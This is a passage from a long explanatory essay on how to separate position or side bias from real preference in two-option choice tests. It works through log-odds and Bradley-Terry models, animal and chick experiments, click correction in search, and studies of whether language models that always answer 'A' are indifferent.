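| Swapping sides within a subject | Removes a constant side bias from the average | Preferences hidden by the bias; habits that change or alternate with the swaps |
| Counterbalancing across subjects | Removes a shared side bias from the group average | Biases in individual scores |
| Restricted random sequences | Remove lopsided and easily matched schedules | Learnable patterns; side habits that the sequence encourages |
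| Testing the empty apparatus | Reveals a large shared bias | Small, opposite or later biases |
| Identical options | Reveal choices made without a real difference | The size of the bias when options differ |
| Forced visits | Remove ignorance of one option | Habits that persist; effects of the last visit |
| Correction procedures | Weaken a habit during training | Preferences with no known right answer; relapse |
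| Excluding biased subjects | Removes choices dominated by side | Weak preferences among those excluded |
| Separating labels from slots | Reveals which of the two affects the choice | Any bias that remains |
| SCOPE's placement | Removes the advantage of guessing by slot | Neutrality, since it penalises biased guessers |
| An instruction to be unbiased | Nothing reliably | May increase the bias |

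## How can preference and position be estimated from the same choices?

Swapping the options between sides keeps a side bias from favouring either one on average, but the average still depends on both the bias and the preference. If the experimenter records each option's position on every trial, a statistical model can estimate the bias and the preference separately.

### Splitting two chances into u and b

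The model uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A subject that chooses x 90% of the time has odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. In the simplest model, an item preference u and a side bias b add up on this scale:

log-odds of choosing x when x is on the left = u + b

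log-odds of choosing x when x is on the right = u − b

A positive u means the subject favours x over y, and a positive b means it favours the left. The model doesn't show whether a liking for the left is itself something the subject values.

As before, a is the chance that the subject chooses x when x is on the left, and c is the chance when x is on the right. Adding the two equations cancels b, and subtracting them cancels u:

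u = (log-odds of a + log-odds of c)/2

b = (log-odds of a − log-odds of c)/2

For the imaginary subject with a = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the log-odds are 2.20 and 0, so u and b are both 1.10. Without the side bias, the log-odds would be 1.10 on either side, and the subject would choose x 75% of the time, rather than the 70% it averages in a balanced test.

The gap grows with the bias. In this table, the preference stays at u = 1.10.

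| Side bias b | Chooses x on the left | Chooses x on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.10 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 96% | 29% | 62% |
| 4 | 99% | 5% | 52% |

Averaging across both positions removes the direction of the side bias, but the preference still looks weaker than it is. With x on the left, a bias toward the left can raise the subject's 75% chance of choosing x by at most 25 percentage points, to 100%, but it can lower that chance by up to 75 points when x is on the right.

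The model corrects for this shrinkage, but choices made under a strong bias contain less information about preference. With 100 choices on each side, the 95% range for u in the second row is about 0.7 to 1.5, which means the subject would choose x between 67% and 81% of the time without a bias. In the last row, the range is roughly −0.2 to 2.4, so the experimenter couldn't be confident that the subject prefers x. Matching the precision of the second row would take about 12 times as many choices.

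### The same model in three fields

Statisticians, animal researchers and psychophysicists each have their own version of this model. Bradley and Terry's version, from 1952, gives every item a positive number called its worth, here written w. The chance that x beats y is x's share of their combined worth, w_x/(w_x + w_y). In 1977, Davidson and Beaver added an order effect by multiplying the worth of whichever item comes first by a number γ. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give the result as:

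chance of choosing x when x comes first = γw_x/(γw_x + w_y)

For the imaginary subject, x is worth three times as much as y, and coming first triples an item's worth. The odds for x are therefore 9 to 1 when x comes first and 3 to 3 when y does. Here, u is the logarithm of w_x/w_y, and b is the logarithm of γ.

Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, writes the same model directly in log-odds and applies it to chess, where the player with the white pieces moves first:

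log-odds that i beats j = θ_i − θ_j + (α/2) × position

Here θ is a player's strength, and position is 1 if player i has White and −1 if player j does. The difference in strength corresponds to u, and α/2 corresponds to b.

The model is more useful with more than two items, because they can all share one b. Eight items make 28 pairs, and showing each pair in both orders gives 56 choice probabilities. The model fits these with only eight numbers, seven for the differences between items and one for position, so it can fit poorly. With two items, u and b reproduce a and c exactly whatever the subject does, so the fit isn't evidence for the model.

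A further term allows for ties. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, used it for people who compared two placements of an advertisement in a chatbot's answer and could also call them equal. For x shown first, the chances of the three answers are in the proportions:

x : y : tie = γw_x : w_y : ν√(γw_x × w_y)

The number ν is larger for people who often answer "tie". Suppose two identical food samples get 40% of choices for the first, 20% for the second and 40% for neither. Their worths are equal, so γ is 2 and ν is about 1.4. If a real pair with x first then gets 57% for x, 10% for y and 33% for neither, people choose x about six times as often as y. Dividing by γ leaves a preference for x of about three to one. This assumes that position affects real pairs as much as identical ones.

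Animal researchers developed their version for experiments in which an animal can press either of two levers as often as it likes, and each lever delivers food at unpredictable times. Baum (1974), in *On two types of deviation from the matching law*, related the presses on each lever (B) to the rewards obtained from it (r):

log(B₁/B₂) = s × log(r₁/r₂) + log k

The sensitivity s measures how strongly the animal responds to a difference in rewards, and k is its bias. If both levers deliver rewards equally often, the first term is zero and only the bias remains. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* defines this bias as favouring one alternative because of anything other than the relative rate of reward, so position is only one possible cause. For example, an animal that presses the left lever more may prefer the food there.

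Bron, Sumpter and colleagues (2003), in *Contingency discriminability, matching, and bias in the concurrent-schedule responding of possums*, therefore used a version that splits the bias into the relative quality of the foods and a remaining bias towards one lever. They gave six brushtail possums a mixture of barley and carob on one lever and another food on the other, with equal reward schedules, and later swapped the foods. The lever bias cancels in the calculation:

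log(quality of x/quality of y) = ½ log[(B₁ × B₄)/(B₂ × B₃)]

B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of presses on the left and right levers while x is on the left, and B₃ and B₄ are the numbers after the swap. If a possum pressed the left lever 900 times and the right lever 100 times, then each lever 500 times after the swap, the result would be half the logarithm of 9, or 1.10. The calculation is the same as for u.

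The possums showed little preference between the barley mixture and Coco Pops, but clearly preferred it to coconut and to barley with 4% or 6% salt. The estimate depends on which presses the researchers count. For two seconds after a possum changed levers, neither lever gave food, and presses during that delay showed almost no preference. Each arrangement lasted until the animals' behaviour was stable, often for 20 or more daily sessions, so the calculation works only if the lever bias stayed the same from one arrangement to the next, weeks later.

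Psychophysicists use signal detection theory, which Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, describe in detail. An observer receives noisy evidence and gives one answer if it exceeds a cutoff, or criterion, and the other answer if it doesn't. In a two-option task, we can treat the evidence as the difference between how the left and right options seem at that moment. Moving the cutoff makes the observer choose one side more often without changing how well the observer can tell the options apart. In formulas:

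z(a) = d′/2 + h

z(c) = d′/2 − h

The function z converts a chance into standard deviations on a normal curve, d′ is the difference between the average evidence in the two arrangements, and h is how far the cutoff has moved in favour of the left. With a = 0.9 and c = 0.5, both d′/2 and h are 0.64, and an unbiased observer would choose x 74% of the time. The log-odds version gives 75%, so the choice of curve makes little difference here.

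In a psychophysics task, one option is correct, so a large d′ shows that the observer can tell the options apart. In a preference test, u depends on both whether the subject notices the difference and how much the subject cares about it.

Koß and colleagues also discuss the Davison-Tustin law, which combines signal detection with the matching law. When rewards are equal, the log-odds of one response are a bias plus or minus a term for how distinguishable the stimuli are, so the structure is again the same. Koß and colleagues show that the two terms can get mixed up when the animal's sensitivity to rewards differs between the stimuli. The same can happen to u and b if position matters more in one arrangement than in the other. For example, if being on the left raises x's log-odds by 2 but being on the right lowers them by only 1, the estimate of u will be 0.5 too high, and the error can't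 be detected from the two chances alone.

### Biases that differ between subjects, trials and items

Estimating a single b for a whole group can hide strong individual biases. Suppose every animal has u = 1.10, but half have b = 3 and half have b = −3. When x is on the left, the first half choose it 98% of the time and the second half 13%. When x is on the right, these figures swap. The group chooses x 56% of the time on either side, so an experimenter who pools the choices will estimate that b is zero and the preference for x is 56%, although each animal would choose x 75% of the time without its bias.

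A mixed model gives each subject its own preference and bias. For subject i, the log-odds are:

(u + u_i) + (b + b_i) when x is on the left

(u + u_i) − (b + b_i) when x is on the right

The random effects u_i and b_i are subject i's departures from the group average. The model estimates how much they vary between subjects, usually assuming a normal distribution. It pulls the estimates for subjects with few or erratic choices towards the group average. Because one animal's choices resemble each other, the model also doesn't treat ten choices from each of eight animals as 80 independent observations. With only eight animals, though, the estimate of how much animals vary will be rough. A normal distribution may also fit badly if half the animals always go left and the rest always go right.

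The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes random effects for items as well as subjects. If one person chooses between x and y, and also between x and z, both choices depend on how much that person likes x, so they are related. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) documents free software that can fit order effects and random effects.

A subject's bias can also change from trial to trial. *Neural Signals Related to Outcome Evaluation Are Stronger in CA1 than CA3* models the log-odds that an animal chooses the left goal as a constant bias plus the effects of its last ten choices and their rewards. An animal that alternates would have a negative coefficient for its previous choice, and one that returns to a rewarded side would have a positive coefficient for its last reward. In a preference test, the experimenter would add a term for which side x is on. The schedule for x's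 side still has to differ from the animal's habitual pattern, because the model can't correct for a mouse that alternates in time with x.

If b depends on the items or the conditions of the test, the experimenter can add an interaction term, which allows the effect of position to change with another factor. Glickman does this for chess by letting White's advantage depend on the average strength of the two players:

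α = α₀ + α₁ × (θ_i + θ_j)/2

He introduced this term after examining 11,802 games that didn't end in a draw. White's advantage seemed slightly larger among the strongest players, although he considers the evidence for this less conclusive than the evidence that strong players draw more often. In a preference test, a term like this would let position matter more when both options are good than when both are bad. Li and Epley's data on faces and paintings may be an example, because people favoured the middle of the attractive sets and the right of the unattractive ones.

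Butler and Whelan describe a more flexible model in which every item has one worth when it comes first and another when it comes second. Two items aren't enough to fit it, because the comparisons "x first, y second" and "y first, x second" share no worths. With three items, the comparisons do share worths, so the six choice probabilities determine the five free parameters and leave one check on the model.

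A constant position effect b changes the choice percentages most when the options are close in value, so position can matter more for some pairs even without an interaction.

### Newborn chicks and the square on the right

Interactions can also make a side bias look like a hidden preference. De Roni, Geraci and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity to the role of an animated agent from observed interactions*, tested whether newly hatched chicks prefer a character that gets hit to the one that hits it. For 90 minutes, chicks watched an animation in which one coloured square, the "repulser", repeatedly hit another, the "approacher". Chicks in a control group saw two squares that hit each other equally. Each chick then had three minutes to move around an arena with one square on the left of a screen and the other on the right. The researchers then swapped the squares and gave the chick another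 three minutes.

In the planned analysis, the groups did not differ significantly in the share of time spent near the approacher or, for the controls, the matching square (b = 0.18, SE = 0.33, p = 0.58). The researchers then looked for a side bias and found that the chicks generally favoured the right. When they separated the results by position, one of the four averages was noticeably different from the other three.

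| What the chicks had watched | Share of time near the target on the left | Share of time near the target on the right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square hitting the other | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Both hitting equally | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Only the 0.62 differed significantly from 0.5. After controlling for side bias, De Roni and colleagues concluded that the chicks preferred the approacher. They suggested that the preference might appear mainly on the right because the two halves of a chick's brain have different roles. The right eye sends its information mostly to the left half, which recognises familiar objects by their features. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't record which eye the chicks used.

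However, a bias towards the right should raise the share of time near whatever is on the right, so a control for side bias has to use both positions. If we treat the average shares as probabilities, the estimated preference, u, is about 0.16 for the chicks that saw one square hit the other and 0.06 for the controls. The estimated side bias, b, is −0.32 and −0.14 respectively, with negative values meaning a bias towards the right. The groups therefore differ more in estimated side bias than in estimated preference, and their mean shares across both positions differ by only about two percentage points.

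The reported interaction between position and condition is significant (b = −0.67, SE = 0.31), but it may not measure a difference between the groups. Moving the target from right to left lowers the log-odds of choosing it by about 0.65 in the experimental group and 0.28 in the control group, a difference of 0.37. The reported 0.67 is much closer to the position effect within the experimental group. A separate test found no significant difference in side bias between the groups (p = 0.58).

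Even a real interaction would have two possible explanations. Chicks might prefer the approacher only when it is on the right. Or they might slightly prefer it on either side, while watching the unequal animation strengthens a general bias to the right. The researchers suggest testing their explanation more directly by covering one of each chick's eyes. They also excluded 207 of the 421 chicks, mostly because the chicks never left the starting corner, so the results describe only about half of those tested.

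### Correcting clicks for rank

Search engines have a similar problem with clicks. People click the first result more than the second partly because they are more likely to look at it. The usual correction assumes that the chance of a click equals the chance that someone looks at the result's rank multiplied by the chance that someone who sees the result will click it. Engineers estimate the chance that people look at each rank and weight each click by the inverse of that chance, a method called inverse propensity weighting.

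Suppose search result x appears first and result y second in 1,000 searches, and people click x 300 times and y 200 times. If everyone looks at the first result but only half look at the second, the corrected counts are 300/1 = 300 for x and 200/0.5 = 400 for y. Of the people who see each result, 30% click x and 40% click y, so y is more appealing even though x gets more clicks.

The answer depends on the estimated chance of looking. If 80% of people look at the second result, y's corrected count is only 250 and x is ahead. One way to estimate the chance is to swap the two results at random in a small share of searches. If pages get half as many clicks in second place as they do in first, the second rank has half the weight of the first. Eye tracking measures looking more directly but misses other position effects, such as trust in whatever the search engine puts first. Swapping results also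 captures the effect of trust, but the correction is then accurate only if trust multiplies every page's clicks by the same factor.

Low ranks make the estimates unstable. If only 2% of people look at a result, each click on it counts as 50 clicks, so a few accidental clicks can have a large effect. If nobody looks at a rank, no weight can correct for the missing clicks.

In a forced-choice test, someone who doesn't look at the second option still has to choose something, and will presumably take the first. Let q be the chance that the subject compares both options, and let p be the chance that it then chooses x. Otherwise, it takes whatever is on the left. This gives:

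a = (1 − q) + qp

c = qp

With a = 0.9 and c = 0.5, q is 0.6 and p is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. For the same two chances, the u and b model gave a corrected preference of 75%. Both models fit the two chances perfectly, so the experimenter needs more than these chances to decide how large the preference is.

A pair with a much larger difference in value could distinguish the models. If a bias adds to the value of the left option, a sufficiently good item on the right will get almost every choice. If the subject compares the options only 60% of the time and otherwise takes the left one, even the best item on the right can't get more than 60% of choices. A much poorer item ended the side bias of only three of the five people Bourret's team trained, so both patterns occurred.

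### What the data must contain

To separate the preference u from the side bias b, the experimenter must show each item in more than one position. If x is always on the left and the subject chooses it 90% of the time, the data determine only the sum, u + b = 2.20. The preference could be 2.20 with no side bias, or zero with a side bias of 2.20.

An experimenter doesn't strictly need to show every pair in both orders. Suppose x is worth 2 to the subject, y is worth 1, z is worth 0 and b is 1, and each pair appears in only one order.

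| Left | Right | Log-odds of choosing the left item | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | 1 + 1 = 2 | 88% |
| y | z | 1 + 1 = 2 | 88% |
| z | x | −2 + 1 = −1 | 27% |

The differences in value add up to zero around the circle, so the three log-odds add up to 3b, and b must be 1. The method works because each item appears once on each side, but it also requires each item to have one fixed value. Pfefferle's mice sometimes made circular choices when the liquids were similar, and this method would wrongly attribute them to position.

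The comparisons also have to connect all the items. If a subject compares x only with y and z only with w, its choices can't show whether it prefers x to z. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, avoided this by arranging 11 options in a loop, comparing each with the next, and adding 13 more pairs. The options were ways of running a hospital emergency department, described by average waiting time and by the weekly opening hours of a unit for minor injuries. Two language models, Qwen3.5-9B and the larger Qwen3.5-27B, answered as a patient, a physician and an operations manager, and saw every pair in both orders.

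Boresta and colleagues calculated u from the differences in waiting time and opening hours, and added a term for which option came first. They then checked whether u helped predict 62 choices between pairs they hadn't used to fit the model. For Qwen3.5-9B, u hardly helped. Always predicting the first option was right in 85% to 90% of cases, depending on the role, and the full model made exactly the same predictions. The full model still produced estimates of preferences. For the physician role, its best estimate was that only waiting time mattered, but the 95% range for waiting time's share of the weight ran from 0 to 1.

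For Qwen3.5-27B, including waiting time and opening hours cut the average squared prediction error from 0.170 to 0.095 for the patient and from 0.213 to 0.142 for the operations manager. The result for the physician was inconclusive. Boresta and colleagues caution that removing the position term might not recover a preference independent of order. That depends on whether the model describes the position effect correctly, which better predictions alone don't establish.

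Finally, the subject must sometimes choose against its side bias. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so the two log-odds are minus and plus infinity, and their average is undefined. Any preference fits these answers if the bias is strong enough.

Statistical software may still give an estimate. Bayesian models, like the ones in *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), start with a prior, which describes the values that the researcher considers plausible before seeing the data. If the prior for u is centred on zero, 40 answers of "B" will leave the estimate at zero, and the researcher could mistake this starting assumption for evidence of indifference.

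## Does choosing by position show indifference?

A language model that answers "B" whatever the options are may have no preference between them, or it may have one that its position bias outweighs. In tie-breaking, which is harmless, the model uses position only to choose between options it doesn't rank. In preference distortion, position makes the model choose an option it would otherwise rank lower. Researchers disagree about which of the two explains such answers.

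### Treating "always A" as a tie

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the choices of 23 language models were consistent enough to come from a single ranking of 500 outcomes. There are 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes, so they used a method that selects the most informative ones, about 9,000 for a set of this size. According to the published version of the paper, they put each pair to the model 20 times, ten in each order, and pooled the answers.

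They then fitted a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed value plus random noise and the option with the highest total wins. In their version, the value of each outcome follows a normal curve with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

The function Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x's mean is one unit higher than y's and both standard deviations are 1, the chance of choosing x is Φ(0.71), or about 76%. The formula has no term for position. If each outcome is listed as "A" in ten of 20 trials and a model always answers "A", each outcome is chosen ten times, and the formula can fit this result only if the two means are equal.

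The researchers tested the fit by checking how often the fitted values predicted the preferred outcome in pairs they had held back. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 50.3% of the time for a simulated subject that answered at random. GPT-4o's average confidence, meaning the share of answers that went to the more popular outcome in each pair, was 90.3%. A pair decided entirely by position has a confidence of 50%, so position alone can have decided at most about 19% of GPT-4o's pairs.

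In an appendix, Mazeika's team argues that "always A" is a strategy that models use to convey indifference when they have to pick a letter. The argument rests on three observations:

- In pairs with a confidence below 70%, GPT-4o often favoured "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".
- For a wide range of models, the fitted values predicted choices better after the researchers averaged over both orders.
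- GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when it had to choose between a car and $3,000. It took $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders.

The published version adds that order effects don't make preferences unsuitable for this kind of analysis, and that only the accuracy of the fitted values after averaging matters.

### Why a better fit doesn't settle the question

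A model that always chooses the same position has a confidence of 50%, regardless of any preference it has between the outcomes. Position effects will therefore necessarily appear in low-confidence pairs, so the low confidence isn't separate evidence that the model was indifferent.

The improvement in fit doesn't favour tie-breaking either. Suppose a subject values five outcomes at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and adds 1.5 to whichever comes first. It chooses by position between neighbours, which differ by only 1, and by value in the other six pairs. If the experimenter shows each pair in one random order, the subject will choose the worse outcome in about half of the four neighbouring pairs, and no ranking can predict which ones. After averaging over both orders, these four pairs count as ties and the other six are ranked correctly. The fit improves just as it would for a subject that was indifferent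 in those four pairs, even though this subject had a preference in each of them.

The averaged data contain a better test. Suppose an outcome gets one point for winning a pair and half a point for a tie.

| Value to the subject | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points after averaging | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |

Each outcome ties with its neighbours, but the points still put all five in the correct order because neighbours got different results against the other outcomes. If every tie meant equal value, all five outcomes would be equal, since a chain of ties connects them. Researchers could therefore take the pairs in which a model always answered "A" and estimate each outcome's value from its other comparisons. Equal values would support the tie-breaking explanation, while a consistent difference would suggest a hidden preference.

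The example also supports part of what Mazeika's team claims. Averaging can recover a good overall ranking even when some of its ties are false, so the ranking can be useful even if "always A" doesn't mean indifference.

GPT-4o's answers about the car seem to be stronger evidence, because they show it was paying attention to the options. But suppose it values the car at $4,000 and doubles the value of whichever option comes first.

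| Sum offered | Money first | Car first |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2,000 against $4,000: takes the car ("B") | $8,000 against $1,000: takes the car ("A") |
| $3,000 | $6,000 against $4,000: takes the money ("A") | $8,000 against $3,000: takes the car ("A") |
| $10,000 | $20,000 against $4,000: takes the money ("A") | $8,000 against $10,000: takes the money ("B") |

These are the same six answers that GPT-4o gave. This imaginary subject prefers the car to $3,000 but takes the $3,000 whenever it comes first. It would also answer "A" in both orders for any sum between $2,000 and $8,000, and those sums can't all be worth exactly as much as the car. Asking GPT-4o about a few of these sums would have shown how wide its range is. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent at $3,000, the researchers would have been lucky to pick that sum, especially since they didn't specify the kind of car in the prompt.

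### Preferences that position can overturn

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, argue that position can change which option a model chooses even when the model has a preference. Their method relies on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature 0, a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so a model that gives "A" a probability of 60% will answer "A" almost every time. At temperature 1, the same model will answer "A" about 60% of the time.

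They present both orders equally often and classify a pair by how often the model chooses x.

| | x's choice rate at temperature 0 | x's choice rate at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for x | about 100% | above 50% |
| Fragile preference for x | about 50% | above 50% |
| Indifference | about 50% | 50% |

They illustrate a fragile preference with a subject that values x at 5 and y at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, x wins 5.2 to 5.1 when it comes first, and y wins 5.3 to 5 when it comes first, so each gets half the choices. To represent temperature 1, they add a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option. When x comes first, it wins unless that amount is below −0.1, a 62.5% chance. When y comes first, it wins unless the amount is below −0.3, an 87.5% chance. Y therefore gets (37.5% + 87.5%)/2 = 62.5% of the choices, so the totals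 now show a preference for y that they didn't show at temperature 0.

In the earlier u and b model, a preference is fragile if u is smaller than b but not zero. At temperature 0, a narrow win and a clear win look the same. Sampling with randomness makes the choice rate depend on how far ahead the winning answer is, but it doesn't create the preference.

Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. Each model was asked to choose the stronger of two résumés or the better of two wall colours for a child's room. The options came in four tiers of quality, and the researchers paired options from the same tier. For colours, they asked each question 50 times in each order at each temperature.

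Three models and four tiers gave 12 colour pairs. At temperature 0, the models chose the same position at least 98% of the time in all 12. At temperature 1, they significantly preferred one of the colours in eight pairs, and in three of these the p-value was below one in a million. If the models had been indifferent in all 12, chance would have produced fewer than one significant result on average. In an ordinary two-sided test of 100 answers, a split must be at least 61 to 39 to be significant, and about 75 to 25 for a p-value below one in a million, so some of these hidden preferences were fairly large. In one résumé pair, the model chose one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other.

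This is good evidence that "always A" doesn't have to mean indifference. It doesn't show how often "always A" hides a preference, because Yin's team selected colour pairs in which the model didn't consistently prefer either colour. In the four pairs without a significant result, the model could be indifferent or have a preference too weak to show up in 100 answers. All three models date from 2024 and were small or inexpensive even then, so the proportions may differ for newer models.

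The definition of indifference is also very strict, because a model's probabilities for "A" and "B" will almost never balance exactly across the two orders. If x's true choice rate is 50.5%, an experimenter would need nearly 80,000 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%. With that many answers, the experimenter would probably have to call the preference fragile. With enough answers, almost no pair would count as indifference. Researchers therefore have to decide how large a difference must be before it matters, just as Pfefferle's team had to decide which splits between two drinks to treat as ties.

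The direction of the bias also changed with the quality of the options. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first colour in the two best tiers and the second colour in the two worst. The other two models also switched from first to second as quality fell, though at different points. This is hard to reconcile with a model that has one default answer when indifferent, such as "always A". A satisficer would switch like this, but it would sometimes miss a better second option, so its choices wouldn't just be tie-breaking. Satisficing also doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle of three colours from the second-worst tier at temperature 0. Yin's team suggests that models may compare options with a standard learned in training, exaggerating the merits of good options and the faults of bad ones, but acknowledges that this doesn't explain the choice of the middle either.

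The two groups differ less in their methods than in their conclusions. Because averaging can hide a preference, Yin's team recommends asking many times at a higher temperature. Mazeika's team collected its answers at temperature 1, so its averages can preserve some of a fragile preference. But with only 20 answers for each pair, a split must reach 15 to 5 to be statistically significant on its own, so a preference of 60 to 40 would usually be indistinguishable from a tie.

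### A life or thirty dollars

In an online discussion of the work by Mazeika and colleagues, a commenter reported re-running some of the experiments on GPT-4o-mini. In one question, option A was that a person is saved from a terminal illness, and option B was that the model receives $30. The model chose the money 68% of the time. When the commenter swapped the order of the options, it chose saving the person 99.999% of the time.

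The average over both orders is about 66% for the life, which looks like a mild preference. But fitting u and b implies that the model would choose the life more than 99% of the time without a position bias, and that its bias towards the second option is even stronger than this preference. If the figures are right, position almost reversed a choice between two options that were far apart in value, which tie-breaking can't explain.

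The paper's first author disputed the figures. He said that when he tried the same prompt, the model chose the life more than 95% of the time, and that sums of money came near the bottom of the ranking in this experiment. When the commenter tried again, using an identical prompt each time, the model sometimes favoured the money by about 60 to 40 and sometimes favoured the life by about 90 to 10. It tended to stay with one split for several requests in a row. Such unstable results from a single pair are weak evidence for either side.

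When asked to explain why it had chosen the $30, the model wrote as if it were comparing two pieces of good news, and didn't mention that the person would die if it took the money. The commenter therefore rewrote the options to state what would happen to both the person and the money in each case. The model then chose to save the person more than 99.9% of the time, whichever option came first. This suggests that a model may also choose by position because the question is unclear, even if it would strongly prefer one of the outcomes once the question was clear.

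The first author also repeated the appendix's argument, comparing the models to people who always pick "A" when they don't care. The commenter agreed that this made sense as a general explanation. The two disagreed more about whether answers to such questions show what a model values outside the test.

### How close do the options have to be?

If position only breaks ties, it should stop mattering once one option is even slightly better. Buchanan and Foster come close to testing this in their July 2026 study of investment choices. When they offered 12 models the same portfolio under both labels, most chose almost entirely by label or position. GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet chose one of the two labels more than 99% of the time on average, while Llama 3.1 8B split its choices about 58 to 42.

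Since identical portfolios must have the same value, this result shows that most of these models choose by position when there is nothing else to choose by. It does not follow that a model that chooses by position must be indifferent, which is the claim in dispute.

Buchanan and Foster write that the models follow this bias only when the portfolios are exactly the same, so it has no economic consequences. But when they summarise their findings, they place the bias among "nearly identical options". If the bias appears only between identical portfolios, it is tie-breaking. If it also appears between nearly identical ones, the model may sometimes choose the slightly worse portfolio, which is a small preference distortion.

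Their other tests mostly can't show which description is right, because the researchers removed the position effect from the data first. In one test, one portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the other, and all 12 models got a perfect score. To score a pair, the researchers calculated the equivalent of u. If the log-odds of "A" over "B" are 3 when the better portfolio is A and 1 when the worse one is A, then u is 1 and the model passes. But log-odds of 1 mean that the model chooses the worse portfolio 73% of the time when it is A.

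If the bias were equally strong in every pair, position would decide a large share of the choices, including many between clearly unequal portfolios. When Qwen3-14B chose between identical portfolios, the log-odds in favour of one label averaged at least 7.7. In the researchers' fitted model, one extra percentage point of expected return adds only about 0.6, other things being equal. A portfolio in the favoured position could therefore win with an expected return about 12 points lower than its rival's, and returns in the study only ranged from 2% to 18%.

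If Buchanan and Foster are right that this doesn't happen, the position effect must shrink quickly as the options become less alike. A model with a constant b would then overstate how much position distorts these choices. The choices before correction, sorted by how far apart the two portfolios were, would show how quickly the effect shrinks.

Both tie-breaking and distortion would concentrate the effect among similar options. If position only breaks ties, it decides when the values are equal, and if it distorts choices, it decides whenever the gap in value is smaller than the bias. The finding still supports Mazeika's practical claim that position effects needn't spoil a ranking of very different outcomes. It gives less support to the claim that "always A" represents indifference, because Yin's colours were also similar to each other, and the models still had preferences between most of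 them.

Buchanan and Foster also show that a model can be indifferent without choosing by position, so always choosing "A" is at most one way to respond to a tie. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further towards a particular attitude to risk, and penalised it during training for treating identical portfolios differently. Afterwards, it split its choices between identical portfolios almost exactly evenly.

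### Picking and choosing

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish two ways of selecting something. People choose when they have a reason to take one option rather than another, and pick when they want one of the options but have no such reason. A shopper who wants a tin of soup from a shelf of identical tins has to pick, and she may take the nearest one without preferring it to the others.

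In these terms, Mazeika's team believes a model that always answers "A" is picking. But the shopper picks because she already knows the tins are the same. Someone who takes the first acceptable flat without viewing the second isn't picking between them in this sense, because she might have had a reason to prefer the second. A forced-choice test would record the same answer for both people, so a language model's one-letter answer doesn't show which of them the model resembles.

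Philosophers who study hard choices, including Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang, have used small improvements to test whether two options are exactly equal in value. If x and y are equal, and x⁺ is slightly better than x, then x⁺ must also be better than y. An experimenter can run this test on GPT-4o by raising the $3,000 to $3,100. Suppose GPT-4o prefers $3,100 to $3,000. If it is exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should now take the money in both orders. If it still answers "A" in both orders, it wasn't exactly indifferent. Mazeika's team changed the sum to $1,000 and $10,000, and changes that large would also overcome a moderate preference or bias.

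The experimenter has to check directly, in both orders, that the subject prefers the improved option to the original. Fitted values aren't precise enough for this. The commenter who re-ran the experiments found that the fitted value of $600,000 was sometimes higher than that of $800,000, probably because of noise in the estimates.

A subject may fail the small-improvement test because position matters more to it than the improvement does, as in the example where coming first doubled an option's value. It may also fail because it can't tell such similar values apart. In 1956, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce described someone who prefers coffee with one lump of sugar to coffee with five. Suppose we line up 401 cups, from one lump to five, each with a hundredth of a lump more than the one before. He can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so he is indifferent between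 them, but he still prefers the first cup to the last. Luce called this a semiorder, a ranking in which the subject prefers one option to another only if the difference in value exceeds a threshold.

A subject with a threshold of 1.5 that settles ties by taking the first option would make the same choices as the imaginary subject that adds 1.5 to the first option, so swapping the order can't distinguish them. Repeated choices with some randomness can, because a subject that doesn't register a difference has no reason to favour either option overall. At temperature 1, one colour was favoured overall in eight of the pairs that Yin's team tested, so a failure to register the difference can't explain those results.

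The options may also be incomparable, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. Someone deciding between careers in law and music may find that neither is better for her. A slightly higher salary in law wouldn't make it better than music, even though she cares about salary and would take the higher one if she were deciding between two law firms.

| Why the subject chooses by position | After a small improvement to one option | Repeated choices before the improvement |
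|---|---|---|
| The options are exactly equal | Takes the improved option in both orders | No overall lean |
| It has a preference weaker than the position effect | May go on choosing by position | A lean towards the preferred option |
| It can't tell the values apart | May go on choosing by position | No overall lean |
| The options are incomparable | Goes on choosing by position | No clear prediction |

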